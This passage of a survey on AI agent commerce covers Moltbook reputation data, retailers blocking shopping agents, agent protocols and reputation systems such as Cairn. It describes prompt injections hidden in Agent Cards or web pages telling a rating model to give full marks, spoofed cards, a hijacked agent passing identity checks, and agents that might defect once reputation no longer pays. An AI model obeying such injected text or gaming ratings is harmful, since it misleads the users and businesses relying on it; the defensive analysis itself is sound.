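The two figures for followers conflict, most likely because the samples differ. Ting and colleagues aimed for 10,000 posts but collected only 3,050 because the site limits data collection. In the larger collection, the five agents with the most karma held 551,000 points between them, despite having written an average of only ten posts each. Zerhoudi and colleagues think those points came from outside the normal voting. A few extreme accounts like these can hide a relationship that holds among ordinary ones.

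Even if the correlation of 0.43 is right for ordinary agents, it is weak evidence of trust. Squaring it gives 0.18, so karma would account for less than a fifth of the variation in followers. The correlation could also arise because agents that appear often in the feed gain both votes and followers. Karma does go with attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents with more than 1,000 karma drew a response to 95.8 per cent of their posts, whereas most posts on the site got no comments.

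The comparison with quality is the most useful of the three, because a reputation is meant to help others decide whom to rely on. Agents whose comments got poor ratings had a median karma of 117, and those with good ratings had 116. Three comments are a small sample, and noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation. But even if half the variation in the ratings were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.02 to about 0.03.

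Chard and colleagues checked the language model's quality ratings by having a second model rate 3,306 of the comments again. The two sets of ratings agreed closely (r = 0.85), though the models may share the same blind spots. Most of the poorly rated comments were lazy or self-promoting, and few were outright attacks. An agent that used karma to avoid them would have done about as well by choosing at random.

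### What one site can show

Moltbook is probably a real agent network, though the number of separate owners is uncertain. It linked thousands of agents within two weeks, which supports the premise that agents are easy to connect. Like Agentcities, it formed before it had a working reputation system.

Moltbook is much weaker evidence about how agents would behave with something at stake. Nobody paid the agents, and they faced no consequences for writing rubbish. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents had no persistent memory between sessions, which makes it hard to maintain relationships. A purchasing agent that remembers which supplier cheated it, and whose owner wants the money back, has reasons to check a seller's record that no agent on Moltbook had. The 3.3 per cent shouldn't be taken as a natural rate at which agents reply to each other.

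The operator could change the behaviour of a large number of agents, belonging to many people, by editing a file on its own server. This finding may matter beyond this one network, because it is evidence against the idea that nobody can steer a network once it exists. Anyone who broke into the server could also steer the agents.

### Websites that shut agents out

Outside such forums, agents mostly visit ordinary websites, and some of the owners don't want them there. Agent traffic is apparently growing fast. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold surge in visits by agents. Cheq sells verification of shopping agents, so it benefits if people believe there are many of them. The number of visits could also still be small if it started near zero. Most of these visits involve only one agent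 and a shop's web pages.

The most important dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. On 31 October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to Perplexity, telling it to stop covertly sending agents into Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising.

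On 9 March 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, by continuing to access Amazon's systems after Amazon had told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge barred Perplexity's agents from those systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

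On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

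The ruling is a limited gain for people who build agents. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws, and the case went back to the lower court. A court could well rule differently on an agent that browses from its developer's servers. Shops can also still set conditions for using their sites.

Amazon soon turned to those conditions. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to exclude Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised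 recommendations. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Security is a reasonable concern when a program logs in with someone else's password. American Express warned customers in late November that agents that sign in with their credentials may lose access, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). But the complaint about recommendations is commercial. Even with better security, a shop earns less from advertising and suggestions if an agent goes straight to the product.

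eBay's rules forbid "buy-for-me agents" and bots that order without human review. Until recently, Muse could still search its listings. One user had it compile a daily digest of watches for sale, until eBay stopped letting it in. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, reports that Muse then sometimes sent users to other websites that copied eBay's listings, and that its access was inconsistent as of 12 November.

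These cases complicate Marro and Torr's argument that platforms can't keep agents out as long as they show pages to people. The Ninth Circuit removed one legal means of stopping agents, at least those that run on the customer's machine. But Amazon still blocked Muse, even though by its own account Muse did not identify itself. The copied eBay listings show that information can get past a block, but a customer who relies on them may get outdated prices or a fraudulent page. An agent that can reach a shop only some of the time is also a poor substitute for shopping oneself.

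Other retailers have let agents in. Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, welcomed Muse while Amazon banned it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Walmart began to admit shopping agents in October, with purchase approvals and privacy protections as safeguards (Sunil, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*). By December, it was letting approved agents act within limits the customer sets (International Business Times, 2026, *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*).

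Walmart's approach may prove more influential than Amazon's bans, because it lets a retailer gain customers through agents without admitting every agent. If it spreads, shopping agents will operate mostly under federated governance, in which each large retailer sets its own terms, rather than in an open environment. Retailers would then need to know which agent they are dealing with, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to buy.

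## Identity, discovery, permission and payment

A customer's agent and a business have equal reason to check each other. An invented purchase shows how they might do it. Maya runs a small guesthouse and wants her 12-page guest guide, which is in her online storage, translated into Portuguese. She tells her agent to find a translator, spend at most $60 and have the work back by Friday. The supplier will be a translation agent that belongs to a company she has never heard of. Published specifications cover each step, but different groups wrote them and none covers the whole purchase.

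Many of the steps depend on digital signatures. A signer combines a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. The check doesn't show who the holder is or whether the message is true.

### Giving the agent access

Maya's agent first needs the guide. It can reach her online storage through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP uses OAuth for permissions, the same system that lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving the app their password.

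Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the agent gets permission. The storage service refuses the agent's first request for the guide and directs it to the server that grants permission. The agent opens a page from that server in Maya's browser, and Maya approves the request. The server then issues an access token, which the agent attaches to each later request. The token works for one service only, and that service must reject tokens meant for any other. The token also has a scope, such as permission to read files but not to change them. If the agent later tries to save the translation in the same folder, the service can refuse and name the extra scope needed, and the agent can ask Maya to approve it.

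The token is good evidence that someone in control of Maya's account approved this kind of access. It doesn't show that she wanted this particular file sent to a translator, and it doesn't include her $60 limit. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so some servers may not require a token.

Agents also make permissions last longer. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that an agent may keep working long after its user has left. The July revision of MCP clarifies how an agent can request a refresh token, which gets it new access tokens without involving the user again. This lets the agent keep working if the translation takes until Friday, but a single approval on Monday then covers all the decisions it makes that week.

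### Finding a translator

Maya's agent next has to find a supplier. Under the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. The card sits at a standard location on the publisher's website, which helps only if Maya's agent already knows the website. Ghumare (2026) acknowledges in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for the foundation that hosts the protocol, that there is no standard registry, so developers have to choose a catalogue or build one. Cards describe skills through names, tags and examples, so Maya's agent would still have to judge whether "document localisation" means what she wants.

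Naming services are meant to make agents' names reliable. The Domain Name System already turns a website's name into a server's numerical address, and two projects would extend it to agents. One is the Agent Name Service (ANS). Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writes that businesses can use ANS to verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether either has changed. The other project, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity linked to an existing domain name. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined the advisory council of the group behind DNSid in July.

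Both projects have backers with a commercial interest in domain names. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS, and DNSid comes from a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries. But their approach is sensible, because the existing domain-name system already works at enormous scale. Its limitation is that a domain name only proves control of the name, and fraudsters can buy domain names too.

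Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys the agent a company uses to choose suppliers. The supplier keeps the agent's software and domain name the same, but nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. A check of the software would find nothing wrong. A record of the new owner would help, but only if somebody reported the sale and the company's system checked the record.

ERC-8004 instead puts the directory on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed registries for identity, reputation and validation. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file with its name, its description and the addresses where other agents can reach it. Anyone can register, so an entry proves only that someone controls the crypto wallet that owns it. According to a later draft, Ethereum's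 *ERC-8004*, the system can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that many entries are placeholders with no working agent behind them.

An agent's entry is also a token that its owner can sell. According to Xiong and colleagues, a sale clears the address that receives customers' payments. But the agent's number stays the same, and feedback is filed under that number, so a new owner could take over a good record that someone else earned.

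### Checking the card and the record

Suppose Maya's agent finds a translator and downloads its card. Ghumare describes two attacks that security researchers have identified at this step. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that the work and perhaps the money go to the attacker. The card's description can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that Maya's agent should treat as data but follows as an instruction.

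Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card. The publisher's software puts the contents into a standard order and format and signs the result. Maya's agent repeats the formatting and checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the address. But signing is optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, notes that anyone reading a card also needs a policy on which signers to accept and what to do about cancelled keys.

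A valid signature proves that the card hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. It doesn't prove that the holder is a translation company, or that the company is honest. The card may still contain a prompt injection that the publisher put there, so Maya's agent should treat even a signed card as untrusted text.

The agent can then look up the translator's record in ERC-8004's reputation registry. A client posts a score with up to two labels for what it measures, such as uptime or success rate, and can link to a file with proof of payment. The translator's owner and approved operators cannot rate it. Clients can withdraw a score but not erase it, and anyone can post a response. The draft that Ethereum published also required clients to get an agent's signed permission before leaving feedback, which would have given agents some control over who reviewed them.

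The record proves that a particular wallet posted a particular score, but Maya's agent can't tell from it whether the wallet belongs to a satisfied customer or to a friend of the translator. People who post fake reviews exploit this weakness.

The validation registry is supposed to provide stronger evidence through independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the task with its own money at stake, or use cryptography or secure hardware to show that a certain program ran. These methods suit a calculation better than a translation, since two good translations of the same page will differ. As of 13 May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had found no working validation registry on the main Ethereum network or the two other blockchains they studied.

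### Ordering, paying and leaving feedback

Maya's agent now sends the translator a message over A2A, and the translator's agent opens a task with its own reference number and status. It offers to do the job for $45. If it later needs something it doesn't have, such as the photographs that go with the guide, it can mark the task as waiting for authorisation and explain why. Changing the status doesn't give it access, and Maya's agent can agree, refuse or pass the request to her. According to Ghumare, any password or token should be sent through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read what passes through it.

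The task record shows what the two agents exchanged, but not whether Maya's agent understood her or whether she must honour a bad deal. A2A doesn't cover payment either.

One way to pay is x402, which takes its name from a web status code for "payment required" that had long gone almost unused. In version 2 of the x402 specification, a payment takes four steps:

1. Maya's agent requests the translation.
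2. The translator's server replies with a demand that states the amount, the currency, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent signs an authorisation with the payer, the payee, the amount, the times between which it is valid, and a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
4. A payment service called a facilitator checks the signature, the balance and the terms, and then carries out the transfer on a blockchain.

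The receipt records whether the payment succeeded, the payer's wallet address, the network and a transaction reference. It has no field for what Maya bought. To show later that the $45 was for a Portuguese guest guide, she would have to keep the receipt with the task record.

The signature proves that whoever held the wallet's key authorised $45, but not that Maya did. The specification leaves budgets to the client's software, so if her agent misread her $60 budget as $600, a payment above $60 would go through as long as the wallet held enough. It would be safer to give the agent a wallet or card limited to $60. Google Cloud and PayPal are also working on AP2, a protocol that adds payment authorisation alongside A2A.

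Finally, Maya's agent leaves feedback and attaches the proof of payment. This shows that money moved between two wallets, which is some evidence of a real sale but doesn't show whether the translation was good. Maya doesn't read Portuguese, so she may learn about any mistakes only when a guest from Lisbon complains, long after her agent has posted a high score.

### Whose permission does the agent hold now?

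Suppose Maya cancels the job on Wednesday, but a copy of her agent keeps placing orders with the translator. The copy comes from the same software company and may carry a valid signature. Only Maya's permission has changed, and the translator can't detect that by checking who published the software.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) argues that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. She adds that people often confuse a piece of software with one running copy of it. If Maya's agent starts a helper to compare prices, the translator may need to know whether the helper can also place orders.

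A service can check whether a permission has been cancelled by asking whoever issued it, or it can accept only permissions that expire soon. If a permission lasts an hour, it can be misused for at most an hour after it is cancelled. But short permissions need to be renewed more often, and if the renewal requests go to Maya, she may start approving them without reading them.

Stronger forms of identity help, but they don't guarantee that an agent will behave as its user intended. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, argue that registering an agent once is insufficient because its code can change afterwards. They propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain. They have measured how much computation their checks require in a prototype but have not tried them in a deployed network. Even if the checks work, an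 agent that has obeyed a prompt injection could pass all of them, because it would still have the right user and the right code.

Longer chains make this worse. The translator's agent might hire another company's agent to proofread. MCP's rule that a token works for only one service would stop the proofreader from using a token meant for the translator. But the translator could still send the proofreader a copy of the guide, and Maya never said whether that was allowed.

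Her instruction contained a price limit, a purpose and a deadline, and implied a few other things. A permission scope such as "read files" captures almost none of this. Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital thinks this is the new part. His *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes the problem as turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check and enforce, without that organisation learning more about the person than it needs.

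### "Know Your Agent" checks

Loosemore proposes that a service make three checks on every request with serious consequences. It first verifies the digital signature of the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. It then checks that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a requirement to ask the person again before doing anything unusual or irreversible. If the request passes, the service acts and sends the person a receipt, so that they can challenge or stop the agent's action.

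Maya's $45 order would pass if the translator could verify a permission to spend up to $60 until Friday. An $1,800 order for forty languages would fail the same check. If she had set no limit, the translator's own rules could still catch the larger order, for example by asking any new customer to confirm an order above $500. Those rules matter most when a permission is badly written or an attacker has taken over the agent.

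Many agents will not identify themselves as agents, though. An agent that works inside Maya's browser can send the same cookies and device signals as she does. The service may suspect automation from the pattern of clicks, but it can't tell from the clicks what she allowed the agent to do. Loosemore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting.

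Protection then has to come from limits on the action, whoever or whatever performs it. A bank could let any logged-in session view a balance but hold the first large payment to a new recipient for a day. It could also ask for confirmation, send a receipt and offer a way to undo the payment. The request for confirmation has to reach the person by a route the agent doesn't control. An emailed link wouldn't be enough if the agent manages Maya's inbox, because the agent could click it.

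Loosemore's rule for the operator's signature is "No signature, no entry", but an agent without one may still get in by posing as an ordinary customer. When services block agents that identify themselves, as some retailers do, they give developers a reason to hide theirs. Services could instead offer signed agents a benefit, such as higher spending limits, and apply stricter limits to everyone else.

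The checks also do little to limit the volume of requests. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400 per cent after a commercial AI platform began to file them. A real resident may have fully authorised each one. He also doubts that experience with payments will transfer neatly to benefits, health or housing, where the harm from a mistake is harder to cap or reverse.

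### Where the standards stand

Different parts of the purchase are at very different stages.

| Standard | Purpose | Origin | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | Anthropic | Revised in July; Agentic AI Foundation |
| A2A | Carries messages and tasks between agents | Google | First stable version in March; Agentic AI Foundation since August |
| ANS | Names agents and identifies operators | GoDaddy contributed | Linux Foundation project |
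| DNSid | Links agents to domain names | Identity Digital | Proposal submitted to the IETF |
| ERC-8004 | Registers agents, feedback and checks | Authors include a MetaMask developer | Identity and reputation registries live; no validation registry found by May |
| x402 | Carries payments | Coinbase | x402 Foundation, active since July |

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now has a role in most of these protocols because it includes both the Agentic AI Foundation and the x402 Foundation. Shared governance makes it harder for Google or Coinbase to change a protocol for its own benefit, but the members still have commercial interests. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Coinbase among the x402 Foundation's 40 members, and all four stand to earn money if agents make payments. Membership is also weak evidence of use. In April, Bloomberg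 Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two competing standards.

There is clearer evidence that A2A is in use, although it comes from the foundation that hosts it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is also using A2A to connect to phone makers' assistants, so that users can start messages and calls through them. However, linking known companies is much easier than supporting Maya's purchase from a stranger.

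Rules for permission are less settled. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, discussed agents in several sessions at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November. Earlier that autumn, its OAuth group considered whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) cautions that a proposal under discussion in the group is not an accepted standard.

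There are many proposals. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. A separate IETF group is working on an identity management system for AI.

Work on recording what agents did is at an even earlier stage. The IETF agenda for a session on auditing agents set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible group, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. Maya and the translator can each keep logs, but they have no agreed way to show a third party who authorised what.

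### The privacy cost

Tying every agent to a person would make it easier to find whoever is responsible for a fraud, but also easier to track everyone else. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The visits reveal an interest in flying, whereas the request reveals a medical condition and a plan to change jobs. If services can link the activities of a person's agents, they can assemble a detailed picture of that person's life.

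Public ledgers add to the problem. The translator's receipt contains Maya's wallet address, and the transfer is on a blockchain. A rival guesthouse that worked out which wallet was hers could see which other suppliers she had paid from it. If her agent left feedback from the same wallet, the rival could read that too. Maya can't remove these records, and ERC-8004 presents such permanence as a benefit for auditing.

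Better design can reduce some of this exposure. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal from February, applies selective disclosure to Agent Cards, so an agent can prove some details about itself and withhold the rest. That wouldn't hide payments made from Maya's wallet. She could use a new wallet for each supplier, though transfers from her main wallet to the new ones might link them to her.

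Buyers and sellers need different amounts of identification. The translator needs a lasting public name if it wants to build a record, but Maya only has to show that she can pay and that her agent has permission. Flanagan notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it. If Maya's agent cheated the translator, someone would still need to be able to find her. The company that runs her agent could keep her name and release it only in a dispute, but that company would then know about everything she buys.

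## How an agent's reputation is calculated

When Maya's agent posts feedback on the translator, it adds one score to a list. The next customer's agent has to use that list to decide whether to use the translator, and a plain average would be a poor guide. A translator with a single perfect score would rank above another with 99 perfect scores and one poor score, and praise from last year would count as much as a complaint from this morning. One false report could also give a newcomer the lowest average on the market.

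Chard and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory built a reputation system called Cairn to deal with these problems. Its formula is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Check, use, rate

An agent that works with Cairn looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and submits a rating afterwards. The rating runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and written descriptions of each level help raters use the scale consistently. Each rating also has a weight, normally 1 if the rater used what it is rating and 0.5 if it only inspected it. The rater can add its reasons, the task, and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, safety and cost.

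Earlier reputation systems for web services remained prototypes because too few people submitted ratings, but agents can submit them automatically. Chard and colleagues wrote an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that shows each tool call and part of the result to a small model, which writes the rating. A web page could contain text telling this model to award full marks. The scale therefore assigns a 0 to any content that tries to give instructions, but this only helps if the model notices the attempt.

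### The formula

Cairn keeps two running totals for each agent, α for good evidence and β for bad. Both start at 1, as if the agent had already done one job well and one badly. A rating s with weight w adds w·s to α and w·(1 − s) to β. A full-weight rating of 0.8, for example, adds 0.8 to α and 0.2 to β.

This is a Beta model, named after the probability distribution that α and β define. Jøsang and Ismail proposed it for reputations in 2002. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, notes that the newer systems for agents largely do the same thing, inferring reputation from past results.

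Evidence fades with a half-life of three days. After t days, whatever α has gained above its starting value of 1 shrinks by a factor of 2^(−t/3), and the same goes for β. Cairn then calculates:

- the mean, μ = α/(α + β)
- the remaining evidence, n = (α − 1) + (β − 1)
- the confidence, c = n/(n + 3)
- the final score, c·μ + (1 − c)·0.5

Suppose a new agent gets one rating, the worst possible. α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, so the mean is 1/3. One unit of evidence gives a confidence of 1/4. The final score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.458, only slightly below the agent's starting score of 0.5.

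| Record | α | β | Mean | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One worst rating | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Ten perfect ratings at once | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| The same agent three days later | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Six days later | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Nine days later | 2.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

By default, Cairn doesn't recommend agents whose confidence is below 0.3. An agent with ten perfect ratings therefore drops out of the recommendations within nine days if nobody rates it again. Anyone who asks about that agent still gets its score and confidence.

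### What the formula protects against

The pull towards 0.5 limits the damage one liar can do. A single malicious rating lowers a newcomer's score by 0.04, and takes the agent with ten perfect ratings from 0.82 to 0.77. A single false perfect rating raises a newcomer's score by the same 0.04, to 0.54, with too little confidence for a recommendation. Two perfect ratings are enough, so if one person can pose as two raters, they could get a newcomer recommended.

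The confidence figure separates unknown agents from mediocre ones. An agent that has just done 200 jobs and failed 100 of them scores 0.5, the same as an agent nobody has tried, but its confidence is 0.99 instead of 0.

Letting ratings fade protects customers when an agent changes. Its owner may switch to a cheaper model or sell the business, and earlier ratings are then a poor guide to the agent's current work. But bad ratings fade as quickly as good ones. An agent with ten ratings of the lowest possible value scores 0.18 at first and 0.44 nine days later, so a cheat can recover most of its standing by waiting, without changing its identity.

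A short half-life also favours busy agents. An agent that gets one perfect rating a day never rises above 0.72, while one that gets ten ratings a day averaging 0.9 settles at about 0.86. Operators can choose a longer half-life, which would be fairer to a specialist with few customers but would take longer to show that an agent has got worse. Three days seems about right for a web service that can break overnight, but rather short for a translator.

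### When raters lie

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where agents repeatedly chose another agent, gave it a job and rated the result. They replaced the 3 in the confidence formula with 5, which makes scores move more slowly, and repeated each set-up 100 times. Some agents were honest but unreliable, and some always gave wrong answers. Slanderers also rated everyone else 0. Colluders did good work only for one another and praised only one another. Others behaved well for a while and then turned bad.

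When raters were honest, the scores were accurate, differing from the true success rate by 0.017 on average for the unreliable agents. The system caught 95 per cent of the agents that turned bad, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. But once other agents began to avoid the caught agents, their bad ratings faded and they got work again. The system could then catch them again only after someone had received more bad work.

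Slanderers caused almost no false alarms while they were a minority. As they approached half of all raters, the system suddenly began to flag nearly every honest agent. This happens because an honest agent's mean rating tends towards 1 − p when a share p of raters give it 0 and the rest give it 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, every honest agent passes when 45 per cent of raters are slanderers and fails when 55 per cent are.

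Counting false alarms overstates the system's robustness, however, because the scores become misleading well before that point. With 40 per cent slanderers, a flawless agent has a mean of about 0.6, the same as an honestly rated agent that fails four jobs in ten.

Cairn's formula does not depend on who submitted a rating. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent keep one Beta score for the quality of another agent's work and a separate one for that agent's honesty as a rater. An agent could then discount raters whose reports don't match its own experience. A new agent has no experience to compare the reports with, so it would still depend on what most raters say.

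How agents used the scores mattered as much as how Cairn calculated them. Chard and colleagues measured the detection of liars with F1, which combines the share of liars the system catches with the share of its accusations that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused every agent with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2. If every accusation was correct, the system caught only about 4 per cent of the liars. Liars who were refused work received no further bad ratings, so the system never had enough evidence to identify them.

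An agent that refuses low-rated agents may still benefit, because it avoids the liars' work, and F1 doesn't measure that benefit. But a strict version of the rule would also exclude every newcomer, since an agent without ratings has a confidence of 0. Somebody has to try unproven agents, preferably on small jobs, and most of the benefit goes to others who read the ratings.

Warnings can be hard to find even after someone has written them. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and find a suitable tool by searching the raters' written reasons. In 894 test searches, the tool that an agent had used for the task was among the first five results 65 per cent of the time. For tools with mostly bad ratings, the figure was 34 per cent. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a tool is safe because a search turned up no complaints.

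The records used for this test held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each. Four perfect ratings, all submitted today, produce a score of only 0.69. Unless agents submit far more ratings, many of Cairn's scores will stay close to 0.5.

### Does reputation make agents cooperate?

A good score helps customers choose, but reputation is also supposed to give agents a reason to behave well. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* ("MASs" are multi-agent systems). In their system, RepuNet, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner after each encounter and scores the partner from −1 to 1. The agent also writes down how it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact and whether to gossip about the partner.

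Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, went through three scenarios, five times each. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompts described half of the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic. In another scenario, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient but good for the community. In the last, an investor gave money to a recipient, the money doubled, and the recipient could share it as agreed or keep more.

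The table gives the average share of agents that cooperated, joined or kept the agreement in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The altruistic prompts can't explain the increases, because half of the agents had them in every version of that game.

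It is less clear that the agents were protecting their future income. RepuNet repeatedly prompts agents to describe how others see them, and this may cue a model to behave well even if it gains nothing by it. An experiment in which agents wrote these descriptions but nobody could act on them would help settle this.

Gossip itself added only two to four percentage points, perhaps partly because it contained few warnings. In the energy scenario, about 90 per cent of it was positive.

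### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. They told every agent to care only about its own payoff and made gossip the only way to learn how a stranger had behaved. In their main game, nine agents met in pairs, and the donor in each pair could pay 1 to give the recipient 5. No pair met twice, so no agent could return a favour directly. In the version with gossip, the recipient then published a message about the donor, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism.

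Game theory predicts that selfish agents will never give if they all know which round is the last. A donor in the last round gains nothing from a good reputation, so it keeps its money. Everyone can foresee this, so a good reputation is also worthless in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

An agent can gain by giving if the game has no known end. Suppose agents take turns as donor and recipient, and help only agents with no reported refusals. Let γ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A donor that always gives loses 1 now, gains 5 in the next round, loses 1 in the round after, and so on. The total value today is (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), while a donor that refuses gets 0 from then on. Giving is at least as good as refusing if γ is at least 0.2. At γ = 0.99 the total is about 198, and at γ = 0.1 it is about −0.5.

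Gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If nobody ever gives, whatever the gossip, a single agent that starts giving only loses money.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, while "chat" models reply more directly. The table shows how often donors gave. γ was 0.99 in every column except the last.

| Model | Type | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end | Gossip, no known end, γ = 0.1 |
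|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

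DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time when it had gossip, even when giving could not benefit it. Kimi-K2 doesn't fit the pattern for reasoning models, because it gave about half the time at γ = 0.1. Some of the averages are imprecise, because each comes from only five runs.

All these games lasted 36 rounds, but the prompts in games with "no known end" told agents that the rounds would continue indefinitely. The prompts also advised agents to reason backwards from the last round if there was one, which nearly tells them the answer. The results show that some models can work out when a good reputation is valuable if someone describes the situation to them, but not that an agent in a real market would recognise the situation by itself. An agent that did might also recognise when its owner was about to leave the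 market and its reputation no longer mattered.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant. Several models did worse even with that agreement. Cairn's written reasons may therefore be more useful to other agents than its score.

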